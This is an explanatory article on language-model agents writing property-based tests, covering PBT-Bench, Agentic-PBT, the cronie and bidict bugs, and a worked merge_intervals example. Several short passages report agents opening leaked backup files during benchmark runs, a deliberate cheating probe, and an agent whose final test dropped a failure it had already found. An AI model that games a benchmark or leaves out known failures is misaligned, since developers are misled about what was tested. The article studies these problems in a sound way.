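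The rubric could easily lead to such mistakes. One of its reasons for dismissing a failure is that the input is an extreme edge case that violates an unstated condition, and a mean of 100 million could be mistaken for such a case. If the agent had dismissed the Wald failure for that reason, it would have stopped the generator from producing such large means and would not have reported the negative samples.

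This is tolerable when somebody else wrote the code. A false report wastes a reviewer's time, and a missed bug leaves the package no worse than it was. The agent has permission only to read the package's source, so it can't make a failing test pass by changing the code. The maintainers, who know what they intended, decide whether a report is a real bug. The agent is also less likely to repeat a mistake in its tests when someone else made that mistake in the code. It still can, because it reads the source before proposing properties and may take a bug for intended behaviour. An agent that triages failures in its own code loses most of these protections.

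### After the paper

In a second phase, Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, several times on each of ten important packages. They replaced the scoring rubric with a second agent that read the code and the bug report, and paid three experts to review the most serious bugs, which took an average of one hour per bug. The team dropped any bug that even one expert was unsure about, then checked the rest themselves before filing anything. An hour of expert time costs far more than $5.56, so human review accounts for most of the cost of a bug report that a maintainer can trust.

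The article on this phase mentions "hundreds of potential bugs" but gives no total for confirmed ones. The team had reported five bugs from the first phase. Maintainers had merged patches for three (the third was a missing parenthesis in a colour code), one patch was awaiting a decision, and the easter() report was invalid. Anthropic has since reported 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities and 629 known patches, as of 2 November 2026, from a separate programme that uses Claude to find security flaws.

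On 1 November 2025 the Hypothesis project released a version of the prompt as a Claude Code command named /hypothesis. Developers run it on their own projects to add property-based tests to the existing test suite. Hypothesis already had a test generator, the ghostwriter, which uses fixed heuristics and no language model. Like the agent, the new command has the model look for evidence of a property in type hints, docstrings, existing tests and calls elsewhere in the code, then run the tests and review any failures. If the model classifies a failure as a real bug, it leaves the test in place and tells the developer. Otherwise it rewrites the test.

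The Hypothesis developers consider misunderstanding a property, as in the easter() case, by far the command's most fundamental failure. They also found that models limit generators needlessly, for example by setting a maximum length for a list when the property should hold at any length. They added an instruction against this, but it doesn't seem to have completely solved the problem.

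## PBT-Bench: how many planted bugs do model-written properties find?

Maaz and colleagues' validity rate of 56% estimates precision, the share of an agent's reports that describe real bugs. They could not measure recall, the share of all existing bugs that the agent finds. An agent that reports one real bug and misses a hundred others has a precision of 100% but a recall of about 1%.

Measuring recall requires knowing how many bugs a program contains. *PBT-Bench* therefore uses 365 planted bugs, grouped into 100 problems, in 40 Python libraries that handle such things as dates, file formats and algebra. A coding agent writes tests for each problem, and its bug recall is the share of the planted bugs that those tests expose.

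### Planting the bugs and scoring the tests

Language models helped propose the bugs, and the benchmark's developers reviewed them. Every bug breaks a rule in the library's documentation, yet the library's own unit tests still pass. According to the project's web page, *Benchmarking AI Agents on Property-Based Bug Discovery*, each bug also goes unnoticed in a ten-minute code review and lies at least two calls below the functions that users call directly. The developers dropped problems that both of their reference models solved, so the benchmark is harder than a random selection of such bugs would be.

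The agent gets the buggy library, its documentation and its existing tests. It can read the source code, but that code contains the bugs, so the documentation is its only oracle.

After the agent finishes, a program runs each of the agent's tests on the library with all of the problem's bugs in place. It then removes one bug and runs the tests again. A test is effective for a bug if it fails with all the bugs present and passes when only that bug is removed. A bug counts as found if at least one test is effective for it. A false alarm doesn't count, because the test fails both times.

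Some good tests also get no credit. A test that always detects two of the planted bugs still fails when only one of them is removed, so it counts for neither. Real bugs cause the same problem. The bidict library guarantees that its putall method changes nothing if it raises an error, but the version in the benchmark sometimes violates this guarantee even without planted bugs. A test that detects only this fault fails in every configuration, so it gets no credit.

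Recall doesn't penalise false alarms. An agent that writes one effective test for every bug and fifty unsound tests gets perfect recall, although a developer using those tests on a real project would have to sort out fifty misleading failures.

### Three levels of difficulty

The developers assigned each bug a level, from L1 to L3, before any model attempted it.

Each of the 87 L1 bugs needs at most one special condition on the input to trigger it. Suppose a library stores integers up to 65,535 in two bytes but wrongly reads them back as signed numbers. Integers up to 32,767 come back unchanged, but 40,000 comes back as −25,536. A round-trip test finds the bug if its generator draws a number above 32,767.

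The 184 L2 bugs need several conditions at once. One of them is in bidict, whose dictionaries also work in reverse, from value to key. The update() method should add new entries to those already there. With the bug, it deletes the existing entries, but only if there are some and the new ones come from another bidict. A test for this bug could look like this:

```python
@given(st.sets(st.integers(), min_size=2))
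def test_update_keeps_old_entries(numbers):
    first, *rest = numbers
    b = bidict({first: str(first)})
    b.update(bidict({n: str(n) for n in rest}))
    assert set(b) == numbers
```

The generator draws a set of at least two integers. The test stores one of them in a bidict, adds the rest from a second bidict, and checks that the first bidict contains them all. Every set the generator draws meets both conditions, so the test fails at once on the faulty library.

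The 94 L3 bugs involve several operations that have to work together. One is in tomlkit, a library that reads and writes TOML configuration files, which group settings into tables. If a file splits one table into three or more sections with other tables in between, the buggy version reads it and then writes a file that defines the same table twice. To find this bug, a test needs a generator that builds such files and a check on the round trip through tomlkit.

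The levels do predict difficulty. Averaged over eight models and two prompts, recall was 66% for L1, 60% for L2 and 51% for L3.

### Recall by model and prompt

The developers ran eight models three times on every problem with each of two prompts, for a total of 4,800 attempts. The attempts cost $2,288 in fees, or about 48 cents each. All the models used the same agent software, OpenHands, with up to 200 tool calls and an hour per problem.

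The open-ended prompt asks for a test that fails on the current library and would pass after a fix, and lets the agent choose the method. Agents could have installed Hypothesis, but none did. The property-testing prompt instructs the agent to go through the documentation and write at least five Hypothesis tests, each checking one property on 200 inputs, and not to hunt for a particular bug. This prompt also lists useful kinds of property, such as round trips, and includes a code template.

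Claude Opus 4.8 was a later addition, with four runs under the property-testing prompt and two under the open-ended one.

| Model | Recall, open-ended prompt | Recall, property-testing prompt | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | +6.7 (1.5 to 11.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | +41.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | +24.5 (18.3 to 30.4) |
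| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | +5.5 (−1.3 to 12.2) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | +6.6 (−1.6 to 14.5) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | −3.2 (−10.1 to 3.5) |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | +20.3 (12.3 to 27.3) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% | +22.9 (17.3 to 28.6) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | −8.0 (−15.0 to −1.7) |

Sonnet 4.6 has the highest recall, but its lead over Opus 4.8 is within the margin of error. The Opus figure also leaves out 23 of 400 attempts because a fault in the test software cut them short. If those 23 count as finding no bugs, Opus's recall is 76.5%. Newer models have replaced both, so a current model could probably exceed 83%.

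Sonnet's gain from the property-testing prompt is less certain than its interval suggests. The developers reworded each prompt twice and ran Sonnet once with each version. One rewording of the open-ended prompt lowered recall to 65%, and one rewording of the property-testing prompt lowered it to 76%. Each drop is larger than the 6.7-point difference between the original prompts.

### Why Opus 4.8 found so little with the open-ended prompt

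With the open-ended prompt, Opus 4.8 found at least one bug in 97% of its attempts, about the same as Sonnet 4.6 with 98%. But it found all of a problem's bugs in only 12% of attempts, against 43% for Sonnet. Opus wrote an average of two test functions per problem with this prompt, compared with 22 with the property-testing prompt. The open-ended prompt begins with a request for a single failing test and includes a note further down that there may be more than one issue, but Opus usually stopped once it had found one. A problem has 3.65 bugs on average, so an agent that stops after one will have low recall.

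The two prompts differ in several ways, so the developers wrote a third to find out which differences matter. It keeps the instructions to use Hypothesis and to cover the documentation broadly, but omits the list of property kinds and the code template. Opus 4.8 reached 81.0% with this shorter prompt, about the same as with the full one. For Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2, the list and the template added 7 to 8 points on problems where every version of the prompt produced a test file. The extra guidance seems to help weaker models but not Opus.

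This ablation doesn't show how much property-based testing itself contributes, because the shorter prompt still combines Hypothesis with a requirement for broad coverage. The developers didn't test a prompt that required equally broad coverage from ordinary example tests. Much of Opus's 42-point gain may therefore come from the instruction to keep going after the first bug.

### Combining models and prompts

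Different models and prompts miss different bugs, so combining them finds more. PBT-Bench counts a bug as reliably found if a given model and prompt exposed it in at least two of three runs. Sonnet 4.6 with the property-testing prompt reliably found 317 of the 365 bugs, or 86.8%. Adding Sonnet's tests from the open-ended prompt raised this to 95.1%. Together, the original eight models, each run with both prompts, found 363 bugs, or 99.5%.

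The developers built the union by adding, at each step, the combination that found the most new bugs. Sonnet with the open-ended prompt was added second, so it contributed more new bugs than any other model would have at that step. Someone with a good model may therefore gain more from a second prompt than from a second model.

Changing the agent software seems to help less. The developers also ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, where it reached 78.6%. It tended to do badly on the same problems as in OpenHands, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two sets of scores. The correlation with Sonnet 4.6's scores was only 0.41. On four problems, Sonnet's worst run beat Opus's best run in either program. Opus evidently has its own blind spots, which is a reason to worry about any model that checks its own work.

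The union also makes property-based testing look easier than it is. Each of the sixteen test suites adds its own false alarms, and the benchmark can discard them only because it has a version of the library without each bug, which a developer looking for unknown bugs doesn't have.

The two bugs missing from the union are the ones in bidict and tomlkit described above. A few combinations found each of them in one of three runs. The tomlkit bug needs unusual input, but about 70% of ordinary generated inputs trigger the bidict bug when a test calls update() with a second bidict. The agents rarely wrote tests that make that call.

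### How the tests fail

To find out why agents miss bugs, the developers sampled 20 failures for each of the sixteen combinations. In each of these, the agent had written a test file but missed the bug. A program sorted the 320 failures by fixed rules:

| Cause of the failure | Open-ended prompt | Property-testing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The assertion expects the wrong result | 59% | 21% |
| The fixed examples don't trigger the bug | 32% | 0% |
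| A call to assume() discards the inputs that trigger the bug | 0% | 31% |
| The generator draws from the wrong range | 0% | 31% |
| The test uses the faulty library as its own oracle | 8% | 14% |
| Other | 1% | 4% |

Example tests are prone to wrong expected results because the agent has to work out the exact output for each input and can't copy it from the library, whose output may be wrong. If the agent makes a mistake, the test fails whether or not the bug is there. With a round-trip property, the agent doesn't have to work out the output, so it is more likely to fail by missing the inputs that trigger the bug than by writing a wrong assertion.

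Hypothesis' *Details and advanced features* compares assume() to an assertion that marks the input as bad instead of failing the test. It is meant for inputs a property was never supposed to cover. For example, negating a number twice should return the same number, but this fails for NaN, which isn't equal to itself, so the programmer uses assume() to skip NaN.

Agents often used assume() to skip inputs that the library should handle. One of the planted bugs in html5lib, which parses web pages, appears only when two values are equal, and Sonnet 4.6 wrote a test containing assume(val1 != val2). In sortedcontainers, which keeps lists in order, a bug affected lookups of items already in the list. Sonnet's test for it contained assume(query not in sl), where sl is the list. The same mistake would ruin the permutation check for the quicksort that loses duplicates:

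```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_quicksort(xs):
    assume(len(set(xs)) == len(xs))
    assert Counter(quicksort(xs)) == Counter(xs)
```

The property is correct, but the third line discards every list with a repeated element, and the quicksort fails only on those lists. The test therefore passes no matter how many inputs it runs. Hypothesis raises an error when a condition discards nearly all inputs, but enough lists without repeats remain that the programmer gets no warning.

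The agents may have added such conditions to avoid false alarms. Maaz and colleagues' prompt encourages similar caution. The benchmark's developers suggest telling agents that suspicious-looking inputs are the ones that expose bugs, but they haven't tested whether this works. The warning is more relevant to some models than others. Under the property-testing prompt, misuse of assume() accounted for 75% of the sampled GLM 5.1 failures and 40% of Sonnet's, but none of Gemini 3 Flash's. Half of Gemini's sampled failures came from a wrong range.

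A property can miss a bug because its input range is too wide. *PBT-Bench* describes an agent that wrote `st.integers()` when the bug appeared only with `st.integers(min_value=32768, max_value=65535)`. The unrestricted strategy can produce these numbers but seldom does. DeepSeek V3.2 drew a cache entry's expiry time from all integers, when the bug appeared only at particular seconds. A range can also be too narrow, as when DeepSeek left control characters out of its generated text and the bug affected only those.

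A generator that produces the right kind of input can still miss a bug by chance. In galois, a library for finite-field arithmetic, one bug appears only for polynomials with factors of at least three different degrees. An agent correctly generated polynomials, but only some random seeds produced such a polynomial within 200 inputs.

Tests that use the library as their oracle have the same weakness that Canedo found in his simulator. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast checked calendar data by reading it back with the same faulty parser that had produced it.

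These percentages are approximate. The sorting program relied partly on surface signs, such as a call to assume() or an unrestricted generator, and may sometimes have counted a harmless one as the cause. It also had no category for bugs that no test came close to triggering, like the one in bidict's update() method.

### Property tests and example tests on HumanEval

Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of test more directly in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with reference solutions. An extended version with about 80 times as many tests exposes mistakes in 21 of those solutions. They chose the 16 with clear edge-case or performance bugs and had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test from the problem descriptions.

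The property tests caught 11 of the 16 bugs, and so did the example tests. Both kinds caught the same nine bugs, and each caught two more that the other missed, so together they caught 13. The researchers found no significant difference, but a sample this small could hardly have shown one. Only four bugs were caught by one kind and missed by the other, and even if the property tests had caught all four and the example tests none, the exact p-value would have been 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

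The choice of inputs mostly explains those disagreements. The function x_or_y should return x if a number n is prime and y otherwise, but the reference solution returns x when n is zero or negative. The property tests all restricted n to 1 and above, so they missed the bug, while the example tests caught it by trying 0, −1 and −7. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, only the property tests caught the bug, because they went up to n = 100 while the example tests stopped at 35. The property in the published test required only that the result not be negative. The test detected the bug because the function was too slow for large n and the researchers counted a 15-second timeout as a detection.

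Before counting, Tanaka and colleagues removed faulty tests, which made up 48 of the 468 example tests (10%) but only 7 of the 146 property tests (5%). Some had wrong expected values, the same error that accounts for most failures of example tests in *PBT-Bench*. Example tests may therefore match property tests only if somebody removes the faulty ones first. Both kinds of test need this filtering, which takes a reliable specification and some work.

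### Attempts to cheat

An agent could get a high score without testing anything, for example by writing a test that checks which version of a file is present. To look for this, the benchmark's developers did 30 runs in which they prompted Sonnet 4.6 to cheat. They found no rigged tests, and recall averaged between 85% and 93%, which they considered normal for those problems. This is only weak reassurance, since it covers one model and few runs.

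In early runs, the software that inserted the bugs sometimes accidentally left backup files in the agent's workspace. Agents opened these files in 383 of the 4,800 attempts, although nobody had told them to cheat. The developers fixed the fault, repeated every affected set of runs, and found no significant effect on recall.

### Planted bugs in well-documented libraries

The developers chose bugs that suit property-based testing, so a recall of 83% doesn't mean an agent would find 83% of the bugs in an ordinary project. Some of the planted bugs resemble real ones. The tomlkit bug, for instance, undoes part of a real fix, so the example from the original bug report fails again. But the developers verified a real counterpart for only a few of the 365 planted bugs.

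Every planted bug also contradicts a statement in the documentation that an agent can find by reading carefully. Much private code has no such documentation. As in the Proptest-AI study, the models may remember the libraries from training.

The agents in PBT-Bench were testing code they hadn't written, against documentation that describes each library as it was before anyone planted the bugs. The recall figures therefore don't show how well an agent would find its own mistakes.

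## Agentic-PBT tried on ten programs in five domains

PBT-Bench uses bugs that its developers planted in Python libraries. Naziri and colleagues looked for real bugs in ten programs, most of which are harder to test than a Python library. They used Agentic-PBT, whose agent reads code and documentation and runs its own tests, and Proptest-AI, which gives a model only the documentation.

The ten programs come from five domains. JAX and PyTorch are Python libraries for building neural networks. vLLM and SGLang are serving engines, which run a language model and answer users' requests. PostgreSQL and ArangoDB are databases. OpenSSH handles remote logins, and cronie runs jobs at scheduled times. GCC and Clang are compilers for C and C++. The researchers ran each tool with Claude Opus 5 and with GLM-5.3-Flash, a much cheaper model from another company.

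### Inputs that are queries, files and programs

A test for a sorting function only needs lists of numbers, but a test for PostgreSQL needs database queries, a test for cronie needs configuration files, and a test for GCC needs C programs. Random text almost never forms a valid query or program, so the generator has to follow the rules of the language. The oracle then has to determine what the program under test should do with each generated input.

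One of the agent's tests checked nth_value, a PostgreSQL function that returns the value in the nth row of a "window frame", a range of rows around the current one. A frame's start can't be of a kind that comes after its end, so the agent's generator chooses the two together. As an oracle, the test used another function, array_agg, in the same query to list all the values in the frame, then picked the nth. The test found a frame where this list had an nth value but nth_value returned nothing. The oracle is only partly independent because both functions run on the same server, so the test would pass if the server selected the wrong rows for both.

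A C program used to test a compiler must avoid operations with undefined behaviour, because the C standard allows any result for them and so no output would be wrong. A serving engine has no single correct response to a prompt, so the agent compared pairs of runs, for instance to check that a response doesn't depend on the other requests the engine is handling.

Databases, compilers and system software also need a harness, a piece of code that runs the program and returns its output. The researchers wrote one for each of these three domains with a language model's help, which took about half an hour per harness. The harnesses don't check the output, and the models wrote every generator, property and oracle. The researchers changed only 32 of the 290 lines in Agentic-PBT's prompt.

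### A cronie test with its own model of the manual

Cronie reads its schedule from a text file called a crontab. Each job takes one line, with five fields for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week, followed by the command to run. An asterisk stands for every value, so a line starting with `30 4 * * 5` runs its command at 4:30 every Friday morning.

Cronie also includes cronnext, a program that predicts when jobs will run. According to Migliori's manual page *cronnext(1)*, one of its options lists every job in a given interval. The agent's test of this option looked roughly like this, without the rounding to whole minutes:

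```python
@given(time_fields(), starts, windows)
def test_jobs_in_interval(fields, start, window):
    expected = Entry(*fields).matches_in(start, start + window)
    assert cronnext_times(fields, start, window) == expected
```

The generator draws the five fields, a starting time and an interval of between one minute and five days. The agent also wrote Entry, a 92-line Python model of *crontab(5)*, the manual page for the file format. Entry works out when the job should run, and the test compares those times with the list from cronnext.

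The test failed on `* * * * */2`. *crontab(5)* numbers the days of the week from 0 to 7, where 0 and 7 both mean Sunday. In that field, `*/2` means every second value from 0, so the job should run every minute on Sundays, Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. In the published counterexample, the interval starts on Sunday 9 September 2001 at 01:46:40 UTC and lasts 80,000 seconds, so it ends exactly as Monday begins. The agent's model gave no job for that last minute, but cronnext listed one. An interval one second shorter would have missed the bug, which suggests that Hypothesis had shrunk the example as far as it could.

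The right answer has to be inferred from several parts of the manual. The general rule in *crontab(5)* is that a job runs when "at least one of the two 'day' fields" matches, along with the minute, hour and month. In the failing line, the day of the month is an asterisk, which matches every day, so by that rule alone the job could run on Monday. A later note limits the either-or rule to lines in which neither day field contains an asterisk. The manual doesn't state the rule for other lines, but it gives `0 0 * * 0` as the schedule for a weekly job, and that job would run daily unless both fields had to match.

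An older version of the program shows the likely cause of the bug. The day check in Migliori's source code for *cronnext* (2016), translated from C into Python, is essentially this:

```python
def day_matches(date, day_of_month, day_of_week):
    if day_of_week.starred:
        return date.day in day_of_month.values
    if day_of_month.starred:
        return date.weekday in day_of_week.values
    return (date.day in day_of_month.values
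            or date.weekday in day_of_week.values)
```

The function ignores the weekday field if it is marked as an asterisk. This is harmless for a plain asterisk, which matches every day. But cron marks any field that starts with an asterisk this way, as Pekeler explains in *How a cron bug became the de-facto standard* (2016), and that includes `*/2`. The function therefore drops the restriction to every second day. Cron itself handles this line correctly, because it requires both day fields to match when either starts with an asterisk. The version the agent tested may differ from the older one, but this explanation fits the title of the bug report, which describes cronnext as ignoring stepped day fields.

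The test could find this bug because the agent's reference model followed the manual. If the agent had translated cronnext's day check into Python, the reference model would have contained the same shortcut. Both lists would have included midnight on Monday, and the test would have passed. The agent could have done this, since it had access to the source code. A reference written by a language model is informative to the extent that its mistakes differ from the program's.

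A reference built from the manual can also fail because the manual is wrong. Pekeler gives the example `0 12 10,* * 2`, a schedule whose day-of-month field contains an asterisk but doesn't start with one. According to the manual's note, the job should run only on Tuesdays, but cron runs it every day. Paul Vixie, who wrote the version of cron that cronie's schedule parsing is based on, told Pekeler this was certainly a bug but agreed it was better not to fix it, because some users unknowingly depend on it. Pekeler proposed correcting the manual instead.

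### Where the properties came from

Naziri and colleagues sampled 500 of the tests Agentic-PBT wrote with Opus 5, 50 from each program, to find out how often their properties have a source outside the code. For each test, they identified the text that states the property most directly. After weighting, this was documentation for 78% of the tests and code for 14%. For most of the rest, it was the project's own tests or an outside standard, or they found no source.

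The serving engines were the exception, with 56% from documentation and 38% from code, compared with 8% to 14% from code in the other four domains. The serving engines' tests are therefore more likely to accept a bug as intended behaviour, although "code" here includes a function's callers as well as the function itself.

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all 500 tests, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 100 of them again without seeing Claude's answers. They agreed on the source for 75 of the 100, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, which is moderate at best. In 15 of the 25 disagreements, Gemini found no source. One of the researchers settled the disagreements and sided with Claude in 21 of them. For 473 of the 478 tests with a named source, a script found the passage Claude cited in the agent's transcript, which is some evidence that Claude wasn't inventing sources. But both models could have misjudged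 the same passage in the same way.

The labels also can't show where the agent got the details of a property. A manual may state the property in general terms while the agent fills in the rest from the code. The cronie property would probably count as documented even if the agent had copied its treatment of `*/2` from cronnext.

In the same sample, the main oracle was a contract in 54% of the agent's tests (including the cronie one), a metamorphic relation in 21%, and a differential comparison in 19%. Many of the metamorphic tests for system software check equivalences given in the manual, for example that `@weekly` means the same as `0 0 * * 0`. Only 1.5% of the tests relied mainly on the program not crashing.

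### How many failures were real

To compare the two tools, Naziri and colleagues randomly picked 30 documented features of each program, such as SQL functions or configuration options. With Opus 5, both tools cost about $2.20 per feature. Proptest-AI produced 6,853 runnable tests, and Agentic-PBT produced 2,352.

The researchers then ran each tool's tests for 30 minutes per program and measured branch coverage, the number of alternative paths through the code that the tests reached. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Agentic-PBT covered more branches than Proptest-AI on every program. With Opus 5 it led on seven, but by a large margin only on the four Python programs (33% to 136%). Proptest-AI led by 5% to 9% on the other three, GCC, Clang and cronie. Coverage is weak evidence of how good the oracles are, because a test can run code without detecting that its output is wrong.

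Two of the researchers took 30 distinct failures per tool from the runs with Opus 5 and judged each one independently. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.69. They counted a failure as real if the program violated its documentation, had a security defect, or disagreed with another implementation of the same specified behaviour.

| Tool | Distinct failures | Real failures in the sample | Rate (95% interval) | Estimated real failures |
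|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic-PBT | 627 | 9 of 30 | 30% (17% to 48%) | about 190 (104 to 300) |
| Proptest-AI | 1,298 | 4 of 30 | 13% (5% to 30%) | about 170 (69 to 385) |

The intervals are too wide to show that Agentic-PBT has the higher rate. Even if it does, the tools may have exposed about the same number of real failures, and Agentic-PBT's advantage would be fewer false alarms for users to sort through, roughly 440 instead of 1,125. Both tools probably found fewer distinct bugs than real failures, since one bug can cause several failures.

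The 30% and the 56% from the earlier study of Python packages measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the agent does much worse outside Python. Maaz and colleagues judged bug reports after the agent had investigated the failures and a model had filtered out the weakest reports. The 30% comes from rerunning the finished tests with new random inputs. A test that passed while the agent was working may fail later on an input the agent never saw, and no one has checked whether that input is legitimate. The studies also used different models, programs and judges, and the intervals for the two figures overlap (17% to 48% and 42% to 70%).

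### 180 bug reports

In a separate search, Naziri and colleagues ran Agentic-PBT with Opus 5 on 742 features and then ran each feature's tests for an hour. Another agent discarded failures it considered false alarms and grouped the rest by bug. The researchers read the candidates they chose to report, reproduced them on the latest version of the program, and sent 180 reports to the maintainers.

| Domain | Features tested | Reported | New and confirmed | Duplicates | Pending | Rejected |
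|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning libraries | 180 | 50 | 30 | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| Serving engines | 153 | 66 | 8 | 36 | 21 | 1 |
| Databases | 240 | 32 | 5 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| System software | 77 | 18 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Compilers | 92 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 742 | 180 | 65 | 44 | 68 | 3 |

Maintainers have fixed 23 of the 65 new bugs. They confirmed all 13 cronie reports. The domains aren't directly comparable, because the researchers chose features and program versions differently for each, and because maintainers haven't yet answered most of the database reports.

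The duplicates are bugs that somebody else had reported before the agent found them. A model might have read such a report in training, so the researchers counted a duplicate only if the first public report came after the model's knowledge cutoff. When Opus 5 found a bug that had been reported before its cutoff in May 2026, they repeated the search with Opus 4.8, whose cutoff is in January 2026, and kept the bug only if Opus 4.8 also found it and the first report came after January's cutoff. The agent also had no access to the internet or to the program's change history. The duplicates are therefore decent evidence that the agent can find real bugs on its own, and that other people run into those bugs.

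Only three rejections is an impressive result, but it reflects the whole procedure, including the second agent and the people who read the reports. The researchers didn't review the failures that the second agent discarded, so nobody knows how many real bugs were among them.

Of the 180 reported bugs, 24 were crashes, unhandled errors or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which a test can detect only if its oracle specifies a different result. One of these wrong results came from ArangoDB's SUBSTITUTE function, which replaces one piece of text with another. The agent's test compared it with Python's replace method on random strings. When the text to search was empty, SUBSTITUTE returned null instead of an empty string. The developers merged a fix the day after confirming the bug.

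### Comparison with fuzzers

Compilers and databases already have fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of inputs and check mostly for crashes. Naziri and colleagues ran several of these fuzzers and Agentic-PBT's tests for 12 hours each. The fuzzers covered more of GCC, Clang and PostgreSQL. Agentic-PBT reached 73% to 85% of the best fuzzer's coverage, which is fairly good for tests aimed at only 30 features of each program. On 50 PyTorch functions, Agentic-PBT covered 1.1 and 1.4 times as much as FlashFuzz and Centaur, two fuzzers that members of the same research team had helped build.

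On the compilers, the fuzzers MetaMut and GrayC found 23 and 4 crashes. Agentic-PBT also found 4, none of which the fuzzers found. But crashes are the only failures all three can detect. The fuzzers don't check whether a feature does what its documentation describes. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches, with a fuzzer supplying the inputs and a language model supplying the properties, but haven't tried it.

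### Behaviour that the output doesn't show

A documented property can be hard to test if the program's output doesn't show the relevant behaviour. Software engineers call this low observability. For example, a line in a crontab can be a job or an environment setting, such as the address for cron's emails. The rules for telling them apart are in *crontab(5)*, but cronie's output doesn't show how it classified a given line.

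The agent got around this by writing a crontab with 1,000 environment settings, the most cronie allows, and putting the line in question at the end. Cronie reports an error if it treats that line as a setting, because the file then exceeds the limit, and accepts the file if it treats the line as a job. The test depends on a limit unrelated to the property, and a model that didn't know about the limit, or didn't think of using it, would have had no obvious way to check the rule. Naziri and colleagues suggest adding probes that expose a program's internal decisions, but they haven't tried this either.

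### A failing input that disappeared from the test

The agent's final tests don't always cover every failure it found. While testing torch.fft.ifftshift, a PyTorch function that rearranges the output of a Fourier transform, the agent found that the function failed when the caller gave it no dimensions to rearrange. The agent described this failure in its report, but the final version of its test no longer generated such calls.

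In PBT-Bench, agents also wrote tests that missed bugs because they excluded the inputs that trigger them, but those agents apparently didn't know what they were excluding. In this case, the agent had already seen the failure. Naziri and colleagues recommend that evaluations consider an agent's reports as well as its final tests, and that agents record which inputs they exclude. Otherwise, a developer who kept the ifftshift test but threw away the report wouldn't know about the failure.

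## A worked example: one agent writes a function and the properties that check it

The agents in PBT-Bench and in the trials of Agentic-PBT tested code that somebody else had written. In this fictional example, an agent tests a function it has just written. Its mistakes resemble ones that language models made in the studies described so far.

A company wants to know when its meeting rooms are in use. An employee asks a coding agent for a Python function, merge_intervals, that takes the bookings for one room and merges any that overlap. Each booking is a pair of whole numbers, a start and a later end. The employee also specifies that bookings that touch should be merged, so [1, 2] and [2, 3] become [1, 3].

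The agent overlooks this last point. It takes "overlapping" in the strict sense, in which two bookings overlap only if they share some stretch of time, and writes this:

```python
def merge_intervals(bookings):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(bookings):
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
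    return merged
```

The function goes through the bookings in order of start time. If a booking starts before the latest block ends, the function extends that block, and otherwise it begins a new one. The fault is the < in the fourth line, which should be <=. Since 2 < 2 is false, the function leaves [1, 2] and [2, 3] separate.

A current model would probably get this right, because merging intervals is a popular interview exercise and the usual version also merges intervals that touch. A model would more easily miss a rule that exists only in one company's request, but such an example would take longer to explain.

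The agent then writes a Hypothesis test:

```python
times = st.integers(0, 1_000_000)
booking = st.lists(times, min_size=2, max_size=2, unique=True).map(sorted)

@given(st.lists(booking, max_size=5))
def test_merge_intervals(bookings):
    merged = merge_intervals(bookings)
    for a, b in zip(merged, merged[1:]):
        assert a[1] <= b[0]
```

The generator draws two different times, sorts them to make a booking, and puts up to five bookings in a list. The assertion compares each block with the next. The test passes because the assertion repeats the agent's misreading, but the agent could have ended up with a passing test in four other ways.

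### The property repeats the misreading

```python
assert a[1] <= b[0]
```

The agent again uses the strict meaning of "overlap" when it checks that no two blocks in the output overlap, so a block that ends at 2 and a block that starts at 2 satisfy the assertion. With < instead of <=, the assertion would require a gap between blocks, and the test would fail once Hypothesis generated a suitable pair of touching bookings. The shrunk counterexample would probably be [0, 1] and [1, 2].

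A reviewer could easily miss the problem because the property is sound. A correct merge_intervals leaves a gap between any two blocks, so it also passes this test. The wrong quicksort property in the first section, which required the output to contain only the distinct elements, would have been easier to notice because correct code fails it.

The example in the request would reveal the fault:

```python
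assert merge_intervals([[1, 2], [2, 3]]) == [[1, 3]]
```

The employee supplied both the input and the answer, so this test doesn't depend on what the agent thinks "overlapping" means. But an agent that overlooked the sentence with the example is unlikely to write this test, so somebody else may have to add it.

### The reference model copies the code's logic

```python
assert merge_intervals(bookings) == slow_merge(bookings)
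```

The agent writes a second, simpler implementation to use as a differential oracle. slow_merge finds any two blocks that overlap, joins them, and repeats until none overlap. The algorithm is different, but it also needs a rule for when two blocks a and b overlap, and the agent writes `a[0] < b[1] and b[0] < a[1]`. This rule leaves touching bookings separate, as merge_intervals does. If someone later corrects merge_intervals, this test will wrongly fail.

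A reference that represents the bookings in another way could reveal the fault. Because the times are whole numbers, the agent could list every unit of time during which the room is busy and turn each unbroken run into a block:

```python
busy = {t for start, end in bookings for t in range(start, end)}
starts = sorted(t for t in busy if t - 1 not in busy)
ends = sorted(t + 1 for t in busy if t + 1 not in busy)
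assert merge_intervals(bookings) == [[s, e] for s, e in zip(starts, ends)]
```

For [1, 2] and [2, 3], the busy units are 1 and 2. They are consecutive, so the expected result is [1, 3] and the test fails. The agent could find the fault this way without noticing the sentence it overlooked, because a set of busy units has no boundary between one booking and the next. This is partly luck, since another representation might keep the boundary. The test would be slow with times up to a million, so the generator should use a smaller range.

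### The property is true but weak

```python
assert len(merged) <= len(bookings)
```

Merging never produces more blocks than there were bookings, however "overlapping" is defined. But a function that returned the bookings unchanged would pass a test of this property, and so would one that always returned an empty list.

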